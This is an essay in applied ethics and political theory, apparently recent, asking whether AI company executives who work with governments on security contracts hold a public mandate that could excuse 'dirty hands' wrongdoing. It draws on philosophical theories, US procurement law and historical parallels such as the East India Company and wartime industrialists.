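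Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that the United States and its allies might join with companies in a single project to train the most advanced models. He thought it could be more legitimate than projects led by large technology companies or individual states. An executive who ran part of such a project under the governments' direction would have a much better claim to act for the public than one whose company holds a prototype contract.

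Even then, a harder problem would remain. Garcia-Godinez holds that a principal can transfer only powers it has. If I don't own a house, I can't authorize anyone to sell it, and since I may not kill people, I can't authorize a killing. He says the same of governments, so spy chiefs who order a criminal assassination have assigned someone the job without authorizing it. But a dirty-hands plea always concerns a wrong. If nobody can authorize a wrong, the executive can't be given authority for the acts that the plea is meant to cover.

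Thalos doesn't have this problem, because on Thalos's account the distasteful act is correct. For anyone who follows Walzer, the best reply is that an act can be legal and still morally wrong. Garcia-Godinez allows the rules that govern an authorization to be legal ones, and the law permits some things that may still be morally wrong, including a good deal of deception and killing in war. If an agency may lawfully do something that is morally wrong, it can perhaps lawfully authorize a company to help, but the authorization doesn't make the act right.

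I think this reply works, but it restricts the view to lawful wrongs. The view then no longer covers torture, the subject of Walzer's most famous example. It might not cover the lie to staff and customers about an intelligence operation either, because an agency can ask an executive to keep quiet but presumably can't license fraud.

### Supplying a tool and deciding for a nation

The main objection to this view is that even when an agency has authorized a company to do something lawful, that authority is too narrow to help the argument much. Authority to supply a tool doesn't include authority to decide for the nation. A firm that builds a bridge for an army doesn't choose which river the army crosses, or whether there should be a war. Similarly, an executive whose company may supply a model to an intelligence service has no mandate to decide how much danger the country should accept from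 AI in general, or what Congress should hear about it.

Defenders of the view can reply that AI models are less like bridges than this suggests. Army engineers can inspect a bridge themselves, but officials have to rely heavily on an AI company's briefings and judgement about what a model can safely do. If the company says its model is reliable enough to summarize reports but not to identify targets, and officials take its word for it, the company has helped decide how the model is used.

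*Divided agency, manipulation, and regret* (2024) explains Saba Bazargan-Forward's theory that agency consists of working out what to do and carrying it out, and that different people can perform these two functions. If you do the working out and I carry it out, your reasons bear on whether I may act and on what the act reveals about my character. An executive who builds what a security agency asks for therefore can't treat the agency's purposes as none of the company's business. With AI, the company also does some of the working out. Garcia-Godinez thinks Bazargan-Forward's model applies only to masters and servants, since a proxy acts for reasons of its own, but on either account the company is more than the agency's instrument.

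Supplying and deciding do overlap, as the reply says, but that doesn't give the executive a share in the whole decision. A court relies on a pathologist to say how someone died, and the pathologist's opinion may settle the case, but the pathologist has no share in the court's power to convict. The pathologist is responsible for getting the cause of death right and being honest about any doubts. If AI executives have a borrowed mandate, it probably covers a similar task, judging what the model can do. The decision whether to use it still belongs to officials.

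Unlike most pathologists, executives also have a financial interest in the answer. Garcia-Godinez lists conflicts of interest among the exceptions that can release a principal or a proxy from liability. If an executive exaggerated a model's reliability to win a contract, the agency might reasonably deny responsibility for the result.

### Two decisions by the same executive

Imagine an executive whose company is building a model for a counter-terrorism agency to flag intercepted messages that seem to describe a planned attack. Tests show that it flags 3 of every 100 harmless messages, and the executive reports this to the agency in writing. The agency has credible warning of an attack and too few analysts to read every message, so it asks for the model anyway. Of the first 10,000 harmless messages, the model flags about 300. Police detain several innocent people overnight.

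In the same month, the company is preparing a new chatbot for the general public. The company's safety tests normally take eight weeks. The executive cuts them to three so that engineers can move to the agency's project, and tells the board that national security left no time for more. The skipped tests would have revealed that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about combining medicines. A customer follows the advice and nearly dies.

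A borrowed mandate might cover delivering the flagging model. The agency knew the model's error rate and, let's assume, had the legal power to screen messages and accept some false alarms. The executive supplied what the agency asked for and was candid about its faults. If the threat was real and there was no better way to meet it, the executive can say, as a minister would, that delivering the model was right and that it wronged the people the police detained.

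The executive isn't innocent just because the agency requested the work. Garcia-Godinez considers a landlord who sells a defective property through an estate agent when both know, or ought to know, about the defect. He blames both of them, and he doesn't think sharing the blame means each gets half. The authorization does change who has to pay. Because the company stayed within its instructions, the state owes compensation to the people it detained. This fits the public-mandate view quite well, since the executive bears guilt as a minister would and the public makes amends.

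It's much harder to extend the mandate to the chatbot. The agency never asked for shorter tests. Its needs were among the executive's reasons for cutting them, but having a public-spirited reason isn't the same as acting on the public's behalf. The agency also couldn't have authorized the cut, because it has no power to waive the safety of the chatbot's customers and so can't pass that power to the executive. A letter asking the company to hurry would have been a request from an important client. Congress could perhaps change this by giving the agency the legal power to put its orders ahead of consumer safety tests, and the executive could then at least point to a public decision. Without one, the executive has traded away the customers' safety on private authority.

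That doesn't prove the trade was wrong. If the agency's project saved thousands of lives, a philosopher like Nielsen might say the executive chose the lesser evil. But then the defence rests entirely on the consequences, and the security contract adds nothing to it.

Delivering the flagging model could also fall outside the mandate if the facts were slightly different. If the tests had shown 9 false flags in 100 and the executive had reported 3, the agency would have got a different product from the one it agreed to. Suppose instead that the company tested the model only on English, and the agency used it on Arabic, where it did far worse. Garcia-Godinez accepts ignorance as an excuse only when the ignorance isn't blameworthy. If the company knew which languages the agency monitored, it should have tested the model on them, so its ignorance would not excuse it.

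Even with honest figures, some philosophers might hesitate to say that the executive has dirty hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jennifer Rubenstein's work on aid groups in refugee camps, where warring factions exploited the groups' food and medicine. By staying, the groups helped people who were suffering but also contributed to harm that others inflicted. Rubenstein calls their hands "spattered" rather than dirty, partly because the groups don't intentionally do harm themselves. The executive likewise only supplies the model, and the police make the arrests. But the aid groups would much prefer that the factions not have the food, while the executive wants the agency to act on what the model flags.

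## The view that a contract gives no public mandate

Some philosophers who write about privatization think a government can't hand over the right to act for the public by contract, in the way it buys software. On their view, the counter-terrorism agency couldn't have given the company that right even by adding a statement, absent from the Pentagon's published agreements, that the company acts on behalf of the United States. If they are right, an executive who does wrong to fulfil a security contract does so as a private person, and can't plead, as a minister might, to have acted for the public.

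### Acting for people and acting in their name

In *Reclaiming the Public* (2024), the legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel distinguish acting for people from acting in their name. A charity that runs a food bank acts for the people it feeds. When a public institution acts in people's name, its decisions are in some sense the people's own, and the people share responsibility for them. Dorfman and Harel argue that if somebody else made excellent laws for us, we would benefit from them but we wouldn't be free.

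In a critical review, *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, the law professor Alexander Volokh (2026) describes the conditions Dorfman and Harel set for acting on the state's behalf. In Dorfman and Harel's view, someone who does a public task with good intentions, and does it well in their own judgment, is still acting on their own behalf. To act for the state, they have to defer to the public's point of view. Officials can't consult the public every few minutes, so they defer to it by belonging to a profession that works out together what the public interest requires, and that politicians can redirect at any time. Citizens have some control over the politicians, and so, indirectly, over the officials.

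War is one of Dorfman and Harel's main examples. When a state fights for its own interests, they think every act of war must be attributable to the sovereign, so a private party can't perform one on the state's behalf. They make an exception for wars whose aims don't depend on the state, such as humanitarian interventions, where it may not matter who fights. On this account, an AI company that chose a military target on its own judgement would not be doing the state's job, even if a general would have chosen the same target.

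Some public bodies, such as an independent election commission, are also free of political direction. Dorfman and Harel reply that an official in such a body "holds a mandate from the polity", while a contractor "holds a right against the polity". Legislators gave the commission its freedom purely for the public's benefit and may take it back if the arrangement serves the public badly. The contractor may use its freedom for its own ends, and the state has to respect that until the contract expires. OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safety stack looks like a claim to a right against the polity, and the Pentagon's refusal to give any company a veto shows that it dislikes such rights.

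### A contractor that meets its targets

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In *The Privatized State* (2020), she argues that private actors who take over the work of government cannot have the legitimacy that government claims. She follows Kant in thinking that when one person decides what rights another has, the first is merely imposing a private will on the second. In her view, a democratic state solves this problem by deciding in everyone's name, but the problem returns when the state passes decisions to private firms.

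Cordelli's lecture slides, *Privatization, Representation, and Accountability*, give a counterexample to the view that anyone who has valid authority from the state, and stays within it, automatically acts in the public's name. Garcia-Godinez's proxies work roughly as that view describes. In Cordelli's example, voters elect lawmakers to pass a law that will create 1,000 jobs. The lawmakers have no intention of doing it until rich donors promise them favours in return for a law that happens to be identical. They pass the law and the jobs appear, but the donors never deliver the favours. The voters have got exactly what they asked for, but Cordelli thinks the lawmakers carried out the donors' will and not the voters'.

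She thinks an official who cares only about getting paid can still represent the public, because nothing in the job forbids wanting a salary. But a foreign spy who does the same job impeccably to avoid discovery can't, because the job rules out serving another country as a reason for acting. A contractor should therefore be judged by whether it makes its decisions for reasons that a public role would rule out.

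Cordelli's main example is WorkOpts, a company that American states hired to help people on welfare find jobs. Its contract required it to serve 1,200 people a year, some of them hard to place, and to find work for 10%. Its parent company wanted a profit of at least 8%. The managers met both targets by giving caseworkers less time with each person and concentrating on the people who were easiest to employ. Nobody in the hard-to-place group found a job. The managers kept to their contract, but they interpreted it to suit the profit target. Cordelli argues that a government has no right to neglect its least employable citizens for the sake of a shareholder's return, so it cannot transfer such a right to a company.

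An AI company could do the same. Suppose an intelligence agency orders a model that must label 95% of satellite images correctly. Images taken through cloud are rare and expensive to train on, so the company protects its profit margins by improving the model on clear images until it reaches 95% overall. The model then meets the agency's target, but nobody in government decided that analysts could do without reliable labels on cloudy days.

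One objection is that every agent has some private reasons. Cordelli agrees that a lawyer who limits the hours spent on a case to play tennis still represents the client, but a lawyer who picks one defence strategy over another to protect the firm's reputation does not. By the same standard, an AI company could limit how many engineers it assigns to a military project and still represent the public, but not if it let concern for its brand decide what the model refuses to do.

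This applies to conscientious companies as well as greedy ones, because Cordelli includes charitable aims among the private purposes that can conflict with a public role. If an executive refuses to let a model guide weapons because they think it wrong, the refusal may be admirable and may well be right. But on Cordelli's view it is still a private judgement, with no more public authority than a decision to save money.

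The theory makes legitimacy depend on officials' reasons, which other people cannot see. The philosopher Elena Icardi has objected that this standard is too demanding. In *The Privatized State: A Reply to My Critics* (2024), Cordelli answers that we can use institutions as a rough guide to reasons. Officials owe a duty of loyalty, have protected jobs and face limits on lobbying, which makes it easier for them to ignore private considerations. A company's managers have no comparable protection from their investors.

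### Private hands with public powers

The best argument against this view is that states have used private people and companies for most of history, as Dorfman and Harel readily admit. The English East India Company ruled territory, private persons collected taxes, and for-profit firms fought fires in American cities. In about 1800 the US federal government had no more than 4,000 civilian employees, compared with nearly two million today. If only salaried officials could act for the public, early governments could hardly have acted at all.

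Privateers are the hardest case for Cordelli. They were private ships licensed by a government to capture enemy merchant vessels, and their owners sought profit. Yet a privateer with a valid commission was not a pirate, regardless of motive. The owners usually had to post a bond, follow instructions, and bring their captures before a court that decided whether they could keep the ships.

Dorfman and Harel would say that history shows what states have done, not that it was legitimate. That is fair up to a point, but it would be strange to conclude that every privateer's commission was void. A more moderate conclusion is that profit-seeking people can hold delegated public power when public law grants it and keeps control of it, though a commission of that kind is very different from an order for software.

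Volokh replies, more theoretically, that whatever is missing from a contract can be added. The government can write in a right to overrule contractors who don't otherwise have to obey politicians, and it can demand records from those who are secretive. Firms that dislike the terms needn't bid. He imagines a business called Rent-a-Bureaucrat, which trains civil servants cheaply and hires them out to agencies. They wear the agency's uniform, take orders only from its managers and have the usual job protections, while the firm's shareholders keep the savings on training. Volokh can't see what public quality these workers lack, and it is hard to disagree.

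Dorfman and Harel allow that employees of a private firm could count as public officials if they met the same conditions, though they call the case "fantastic". Cordelli says that such a firm would no longer be private in the sense that matters. Volokh finds this exasperating, since a company with shareholders is private in the ordinary meaning of the word, but he also sees that he and Cordelli could both welcome the same arrangement and disagree only about whether to call it privatization.

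The dispute over the word "private" matters less for AI executives than it seems to, because both sides can accept that a firm would act for the public if officials could really direct its work. Volokh argues only that a contract could in principle give officials that control, and he grants that ordinary voters may reasonably oppose a real proposal that lacks such terms. The published parts of the Pentagon's agreements do not give officials that kind of control over how a company makes its decisions.

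Volokh also argues that the public sector gets too much credit. Jurors exercise the state's power and apply their own views, and it is a crime for a politician to pressure them. Independent agencies may be harder to control than contractors, because a government can let a contract lapse but has to persuade the legislature to amend a statute. In *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, Kate Vredenburgh argues that policymaking by public bureaucracies faces challenges to its legitimacy similar to those Cordelli raises against privatization. *Privatization, Information and Incentives* (1987) makes a related point in economics, treating public and private provision as two ways of delegating authority that differ mainly in how easily the government can intervene. Intervening is generally easier when the provider is public, but a promise not to intervene is more believable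 when the provider is private, which can improve the provider's incentives.

These are good reasons to doubt that civil servants always act in our name. But they don't help the executive much, because flaws in a minister's mandate don't give the executive one.

Cordelli also worries, more practically, that a state which outsources a great deal may lose the ability to enforce its contracts. Skilled people leave for better-paid private jobs, and officials stop learning what the work costs or what good results look like. Volokh answers that he can tell whether painters have done a decent job on his house without being able to paint. But officials can't judge a new AI model nearly as easily as he can judge a paint job.

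The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly, which is some evidence for Volokh, but the work only moved to other companies' models. Cordelli draws a comparison with people who live on charity. Having ten benefactors instead of one may make it easier for them to escape a cruel one, but they still depend on private decisions. She accepts that private contractors can have provisional legitimacy in states that already rely on them, but only if the contractors are committed to ending the arrangement. Companies that give the government discounts in the hope of larger contracts are unlikely to meet that condition.

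### What American law reserves to officials

American law also holds that some work can't be contracted out. A 1998 statute defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it (Congressional Research Service, 2014). This is nearly circular, since it reserves for officials the work that needs officials. White House policy also had its own definition for a time, and the Service reported concerns that having two definitions had led contractors to do work that belonged to government staff. In 2011 the White House budget office issued a policy letter meant to establish a single definition based on the statute's.

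The examples are more informative than the definition. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 7.5* (2026), part of the rulebook for government purchasing, contractors may not command military forces, direct intelligence operations, determine foreign policy, supervise federal employees, decide what the government buys or even draft an agency's testimony to Congress. An executive whose company did any of these things under an ordinary service contract could hardly cite the contract as authority, because the regulation forbids agencies to contract for such work.

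A second list covers work that contractors may usually do but that comes close to tasks reserved for government officials. It includes analyses and "strategy options" for officials who are developing policy, training courses, legal advice, and situations where people might mistake contractors for agency staff. The AI companies' threat briefings and seminars probably fall here, as does the work of OpenAI's engineers if they sit among officers at a combatant command. Under a newer version of the rules, published as *FAR Overhaul*, such work may "cross the line" depending on how the contractor or the government handles it. Agencies are applying the overhaul through temporary departures from the old text while formal rulemaking continues, according to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026).

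Neither list mentions building or tuning an AI model. Federal agencies routinely buy models, and the computing to run them, from private firms, and GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, cites more effective weapon systems as one use. Lawyers who advise contractors tend to treat tuning as a commercial matter. The National Law Review discusses whether retraining a model after the award exceeds the scope of the contract or counts as ordinary software maintenance. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* says that the Pentagon needs to negotiate intellectual-property rights before it can modify a contractor's system, and that it may need the contractor to make the changes. So a company that adapts a model for the military is most likely a supplier in law.

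That could change depending on how officials use the model. Before an agency seeks bids, someone must certify in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental, and must consider how far the contractor's work or products restrict officials' discretion and accountability. A targeting officer might have four minutes to review 200 buildings that a model has ranked. The decision is still the officer's if there is time to examine the evidence and the officer can reject the ranking. But if there is only time to approve the top ten, the ranking has largely determined the decision, and the people who trained the model have influenced it far more than one would expect from the contract.

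Agencies seem to know this. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a US Special Operations Command notice about using AI to help review bids. The command promises that officials will make every final judgement and that it won't delegate "decision-making authority to any AI tool". Making sure that a busy official does more than agree with the AI is much harder than writing such a promise.

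The legal rule doesn't prove that executives have no mandate. Under the rule, a contract is improper if the work is reserved for officials, but work that isn't reserved can still be public. The second list includes detaining and transporting prisoners, which is plainly public work even though the law sometimes lets contractors do it. American courts also give inmates of private prisons the same constitutional rights as other inmates, as Volokh notes. (Israel's Supreme Court, by contrast, struck down a law allowing private prisons in 2009, partly because the companies would be pursuing profit.) The rule's reach is also limited. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction", a flexible kind of deal for prototypes that mostly falls outside the purchasing regulation.

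The rule does show that the government thinks authority lies with its officials, since companies may do military work only on the understanding that officials will make the decisions. The regulation also makes an exception for people the government appoints to its own staff, which suggests that a technology executive who wants public authority would do better to join the government than to sell to it.

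### Five tests of a public mandate

A public mandate comes from a recognised public procedure, so the most basic test is whether a public authority appointed the person to the role. The holder must also answer to the public, and there are four signs of this. The holder has a duty to obey lawful instructions from public superiors, which is the control that Dorfman and Harel look for. The holder is open to inspection, since outsiders can't observe anyone's reasons and have to judge by records and conduct. A public authority can remove the holder, and it can also punish them for misusing the role, beyond the penalties that any private person or company would face.

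Appointment matters most. A city can inspect a restaurant's kitchen and close it down, but that doesn't make the chef a city official, because the city didn't appoint the chef. The other tests allow for exceptions. Judges hold public office even though no minister may tell them how to decide a case and, in the American federal courts, they are very hard to remove. So someone who fails one test may still have a mandate, but someone who fails nearly all of them, including appointment, almost certainly doesn't.

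An AI company with a prototype agreement has a weak claim to a public mandate. The Pentagon selects the company, but the company selects its chief executive. The executive has to see that the company performs the contract, but that is a promise between two parties, not a duty to obey orders. The Pentagon can inspect what the agreement allows. If it is unhappy, it can stop buying and shut the company out of future work.

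The government controls an engineer with a security clearance more closely than it controls the chief executive who employs them. It investigates the engineer's background, can prosecute them for leaking secrets, and can end their part in the work overnight by withdrawing the clearance. But a clearance only permits the engineer to see information. It doesn't appoint them to any public role, and they still work for the company.

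The Army's Detachment 201 is different because its members are military officers. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technologists as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. According to the Army's announcement, *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), they were to serve part-time as senior advisers. Reserve officers hold their commissions at the President's pleasure and are subject to military law when on duty. If one of them, acting on orders, did something both justified and wrong, they could claim dirty hands as any other officer could.

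But the commission covers only their Army work. When Bosworth makes decisions about Meta's models, he does so as Meta's employee. The arrangement also raises an acute form of Cordelli's problem, because these officers advise an institution that buys technology from companies like their own. Their oath gives them a public duty, but their companies still pay part of their salaries.

In the Second World War, some American industrialists went further and joined the government. William Knudsen left the presidency of General Motors in 1940 to help run the country's arms production, and soon became co-head of the Office of Production Management. In January 1942 President Roosevelt replaced that office with a new War Production Board, put Donald Nelson of the retailer Sears, Roebuck in charge, and made Knudsen a lieutenant general. Knudsen had no board of directors to protect his position. If he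 had got his hands dirty in that job, he would have done so as a public official.

Many of his colleagues were "dollar-a-year men", who took a token government salary while their companies went on paying them. In 1942, then-Senator Harry Truman's committee investigating the war effort objected to this practice because it left officials dependent on firms that did business with the government. The committee didn't doubt that the men held public office, but it worried about whom they would serve, a separate question that the five tests don't fully answer.

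The East India Company is the strongest evidence that a corporation can hold public power. It began in 1600 with a royal charter to trade, and from 1765 it had the right to collect the revenues of Bengal. Its shareholders elected its directors. In his *Speech on Fox's East India Bill* (1783), the politician Edmund Burke argued that the Company had abused this power and that Parliament should take control. He said that political power over other people can't exist simply for the benefit of whoever holds it. He called such power a trust, and said "it is of the very essence of every trust to be rendered accountable". In his view, the Company should be accountable to Parliament because Parliament had given it that trust.

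The House of Lords defeated that bill, but an act of 1784 created a government board that could read the Company's papers and direct its civil and military affairs. The act also let the Crown recall the Company's governors. In 1787 the Commons impeached Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, though the Lords acquitted him eight years later. So a profit-making company did exercise public authority, and it came closer to a proper mandate as the state took more control of it. Even then it answered to Parliament, and the people of Bengal had no say.

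Burke's idea of a trust might appeal to an AI executive who feels responsible for a powerful technology. But Burke meant that somebody else could call the directors to account and take their power away, so it wasn't enough for them to think of themselves as trustees.

| Case | Public appointment | Duty to obey instructions | Openness to inspection | Removal by public authority | Liability to public sanction |
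|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor under a prototype agreement | No | Only as the contract provides | Only as the contract provides | No; the state can end the contract | Ordinary law and loss of contracts |
| Engineer with a security clearance | No | Security rules; otherwise the employer's orders | Yes, for security matters | Can lose access, but not the job | Yes, for mishandling secrets |
| Detachment 201 officers | Yes, part-time | Yes, in Army work | Yes, in Army work | Can lose the commission, but not the company job | Yes, under military law when on duty |
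| Industrialists in US wartime posts | Yes | Yes | Yes, including by Congress | Yes | Yes, as officials |
| East India Company | By charter; shareholders chose the directors | Yes, from 1784 | Partial from 1773, much fuller from 1784 | Crown could recall governors from 1784 | Yes, including impeachment |

### Who can dismiss an AI chief executive

Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 shows how different an AI chief executive's position is from Knudsen's. As in most companies, the board of directors hires and fires the chief executive, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), the trustees may not directly own company stock. On almost all other matters, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders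 carries 50.1% of the vote. That control ends once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

So the people best placed to remove Dario Amodei, one of those founders, are directors chosen mostly by the trust. This may be a better arrangement than most companies have. Trustees without shares have less reason to put profit first, which partly answers Cordelli's worry about private reasons. But this is a legal trust, not a political trust in Burke's sense, because voters don't choose the trustees, Congress can't question them as it would question a cabinet secretary about a subordinate, and the company can amend the trust's power.

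The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is another example, since Amodei kept his job throughout. No public official had a vote when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, or when it reinstated him days later after staff and investors rebelled.

### What the 2026 bills would change

Congress could bring AI executives under closer public control without appointing them to government posts. By early December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company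 released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

These measures would make companies much more open to inspection. An evaluator who works in the building can see things that a company might leave out of a briefing. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually inspect data centres and approve the largest training runs in advance, much as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. He also envisages sanctions for companies that break the rules, which would increase the power to punish them.

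The bills would require only partial obedience to the government. A regulator that can refuse permission can stop a company from doing something, but it doesn't run the company. Under the SAFE AI Act the government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is closer to giving orders. But those limits wouldn't make a company an agent of the government, just as a speed limit doesn't make bus drivers agents of the highway authority.

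None of the provisions Transformer describes would have a public authority appoint or dismiss chief executives. Federal meat inspectors work inside American slaughterhouses every day, but the plant managers remain private agents. Executives at an AI company would likewise remain private agents if government evaluators worked there. If an evaluator approved a model that later did harm, people could reasonably ask what the evaluator had missed, but the executive who decided to release it would still have made a private decision.

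De Wijze would have the public answer for wrongs done in its name, but the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That treats the harm as the company's own, which suggests that the company is not acting on a mandate borrowed from the public.

To make executives public agents, the government would have to take over some of their work and appoint them to do it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe one way this might happen, a "US National Project" in which the government races to develop advanced AI and brings in existing private efforts. An executive who accepted a post in such a project, under orders and subject to dismissal, would be in much the same position as Knudsen. Barnett and Scher think the project would carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, so they would be unlikely to recommend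 it as a way to give executives a mandate.

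## The view that power alone can dirty an executive's hands

AI executives might have dirty hands even if they are private agents. Some philosophers think that anyone can end up having to wrong somebody to prevent a disaster, and that public office only makes this more likely. On this view, an executive can have dirty hands without any share in a public mandate if they have so much control over other people's safety that doing nothing is also a decision about who gets hurt.

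### Dirty hands outside politics

C. A. J. Coady, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dirty hands, sees no good way to confine the idea to politics. If a leader may kill innocent people to save a community's way of life, he asks, why may nobody do the same for a family? A mother trying to keep her children alive in a refugee camp may feel necessity as strongly as any head of government. Walzer argued that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is "literally unbearable". Coady replies that a single murder can be unbearable for the victim's relatives. He also wonders why we don't find it unbearable to slaughter hundreds of thousands of innocent people to save our own communities.

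If the mother's case is no weaker than the minister's, Coady's argument could support giving Walzer's exemption to both or to neither. Coady himself is suspicious of the exemption. Anyone who wants to extend it to AI executives needs an account of how dirty hands arise that doesn't depend on politics.

The philosopher Lisa Tessman offered an account of dirty hands in 2023. She distinguishes two questions that people can ask about the same choice, "What ought to happen?" and "What ought I to do?" People ask the first from an outsider's view, in which they are each just one person among many. The second is about their own conduct and what they owe to particular people. In Tessman's view, people get dirty hands when they ask both questions, get conflicting answers, and act on the answer to the first.

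In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother in a Nazi camp must give up one of her two children or lose both. Tessman thinks that if the mother simply picks one, she suffers a terrible, unavoidable moral failure but doesn't have dirty hands. Her hands do become dirty if she keeps her son because he is older and more likely to survive, since she has then judged her children as an administrator might. Tessman thinks this makes her failure different in kind, but not worse.

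Most of Tessman's examples involve people without political power. In one, a teacher hiding with 24 children from a school gunman has to decide whether to open the classroom door for another child. Hospital administrators who ration scarce treatment are in a similar position. Political leaders run a greater risk of dirty hands, partly because they can do terrible things that most people can't, but Tessman thinks they are far from the only ones who face it.

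She also limits the idea to wrongs that nothing can make up for. If I break a trivial promise so that I can help someone in urgent need, the good I do more than makes up for the broken promise, and I don't have dirty hands. Neither does an executive who delivers a product late to deal with a security threat.

Tessman's account fits AI executives quite well, because deciding which dangerous requests a popular model should refuse means thinking about millions of people at once. But Tessman argues that the answers to her two questions can't be compared, so nobody can know that acting on the first was right. They can say at most that it wasn't clearly wrong. An executive who relied on this account therefore couldn't confidently claim that national security required the act.

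Coady distinguishes dirty hands from true moral dilemmas. Morality counts equally against both options in a true dilemma, but a person with dirty hands is supposed to have one necessary course of action. Tessman calls a conflict a dilemma whenever some wrong remains after the choice, even if one option was better. Their disagreement is partly about terminology, but an executive who pleads necessity is relying on Coady's description, not Tessman's.

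People with very little power may get dirty hands too. *Dirty Hands as a Weapon of the Weak* (2023) finds them in everyday resistance to injustice, some of which uses subterfuge and betrayal. So a person needs only enough control to affect an outcome, not power in the ordinary sense. A powerful executive will face dirty-hands choices more often and with more at stake.

### Why politics may still be special

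Bernard Williams thought that politicians often have to do wrong, and in distinctive ways. According to Coady, Williams's list of the "disagreeable or distasteful" things they do includes lying, breaking promises, siding with unpleasant allies and, in high positions, coercion up to blackmail. Williams put graver acts in a separate category, which he called violence.

Coady objects that most of the acts on the first list are wrong only in normal circumstances. The list also does little to distinguish politics from business, where people break promises and side with unpleasant allies too. Violence distinguishes politics better, since a chief executive can't lawfully order a bombing, though an executive may be able to supply the software that selects the targets.

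Nick and de Wijze describe two models of dirty hands that differ on whether private people can have them. They link Williams with a Machiavellian model, in which the duties of public life clash with a person's private virtue. A private executive has no such public duties, so the clash can't arise. In the model they name after Walzer, respecting moral rules clashes with getting the best results, and anyone can face that clash. Scholars have applied this model to medicine and business as well as war.

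Thomas Nagel, in *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, gives the most detailed argument for treating public action differently from private action. He compares two ways of moving money from someone with an income of $100,000 a year to someone with an income of $2,000. The poorer person could rob the richer one at gunpoint, or the government could withhold part of the richer person's salary in tax and give some of it to the poorer one in welfare payments. The money may end up in the same place, so the result can't explain why only the tax is acceptable. Nagel thinks taxation is legitimate because an institution designed for such purposes imposes it impersonally.

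He says the same about conscription. If a gang is robbing two people, one of them can't force the other to join the fight, but a state can sometimes force people into its army. How ruthless an official may be depends on the moral features of the official's institution. A legislature can concentrate on results partly because courts protect individuals from it and voters can replace its members. An official who kept the power without those limits would lose the permission to use it ruthlessly.

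In a footnote, Nagel says that much of this applies to some degree to universities, political parties, charities and revolutionary movements. He doesn't mention companies, though nothing in the argument excludes them in principle. But a company would need limits that served the same purpose as courts and elections, and a board of directors is a weak substitute for either.

In another footnote, which is even closer to the case of the AI executive, Nagel imagines a giant with immense power over millions of ordinary people. He asks whether the giant would have to act mainly on impersonal grounds, as a state should, and doubts it, because the giant would presumably have a personal life with its own claims. Power alone, then, doesn't make a private person like a state, and it doesn't reduce the person's blame either. Nagel allows that a defective institution can bear part of an official's responsibility,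 but says this excuse becomes less plausible the more powerful and independent the official is.

Tessman and Nagel can both be right, because they mainly discuss different things. Tessman explains how someone comes to face a terrible choice, and Nagel explains who may resolve one by methods that would be wrong for a private person. An executive could face such a choice without being permitted to use those methods.

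### The cryptography statement of December 2026

AI companies have some powers that only states used to have, and outsiders may not know when a company acquires a new one. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will first run inside the companies that develop them. They found that rules for this internal use appeared to be absent. One of their fears is that a company could accumulate enough power unnoticed to disrupt democratic institutions.

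On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. A spy agency would once have been the most likely to make such a discovery. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

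The public had already had a confusing week. On 2 December the NSA urged faster upgrades to encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. In its own notice that day, it called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Yet the NSA also joined two other government bodies in saying there was no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the danger was, and that the price of bitcoin plunged.

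The companies had to balance two aims, warning everyone and limiting misuse. If they had published everything, every bank, hospital and messaging service could have checked whether it relied on the weak mathematics and replaced the most exposed systems first. But criminals and hostile states would have had the same information, and they could probably have attacked faster than most organizations could upgrade. No single company could fix the problem before it was announced, as a company often can with a fault in its own software, because the weakness was in mathematical methods used worldwide.

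Keeping the weaknesses secret would also have been dangerous. The companies noted that laboratories outside the United States do this research too, so someone else might find the same weaknesses and tell nobody. People would go on trusting encryption that a rival could break. An eavesdropper could also store messages now and read them later.

The companies and the government told everyone to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that is designed to withstand quantum computers and doesn't share these weaknesses. But they withheld the details that would help an attacker. Both companies also brought forward their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

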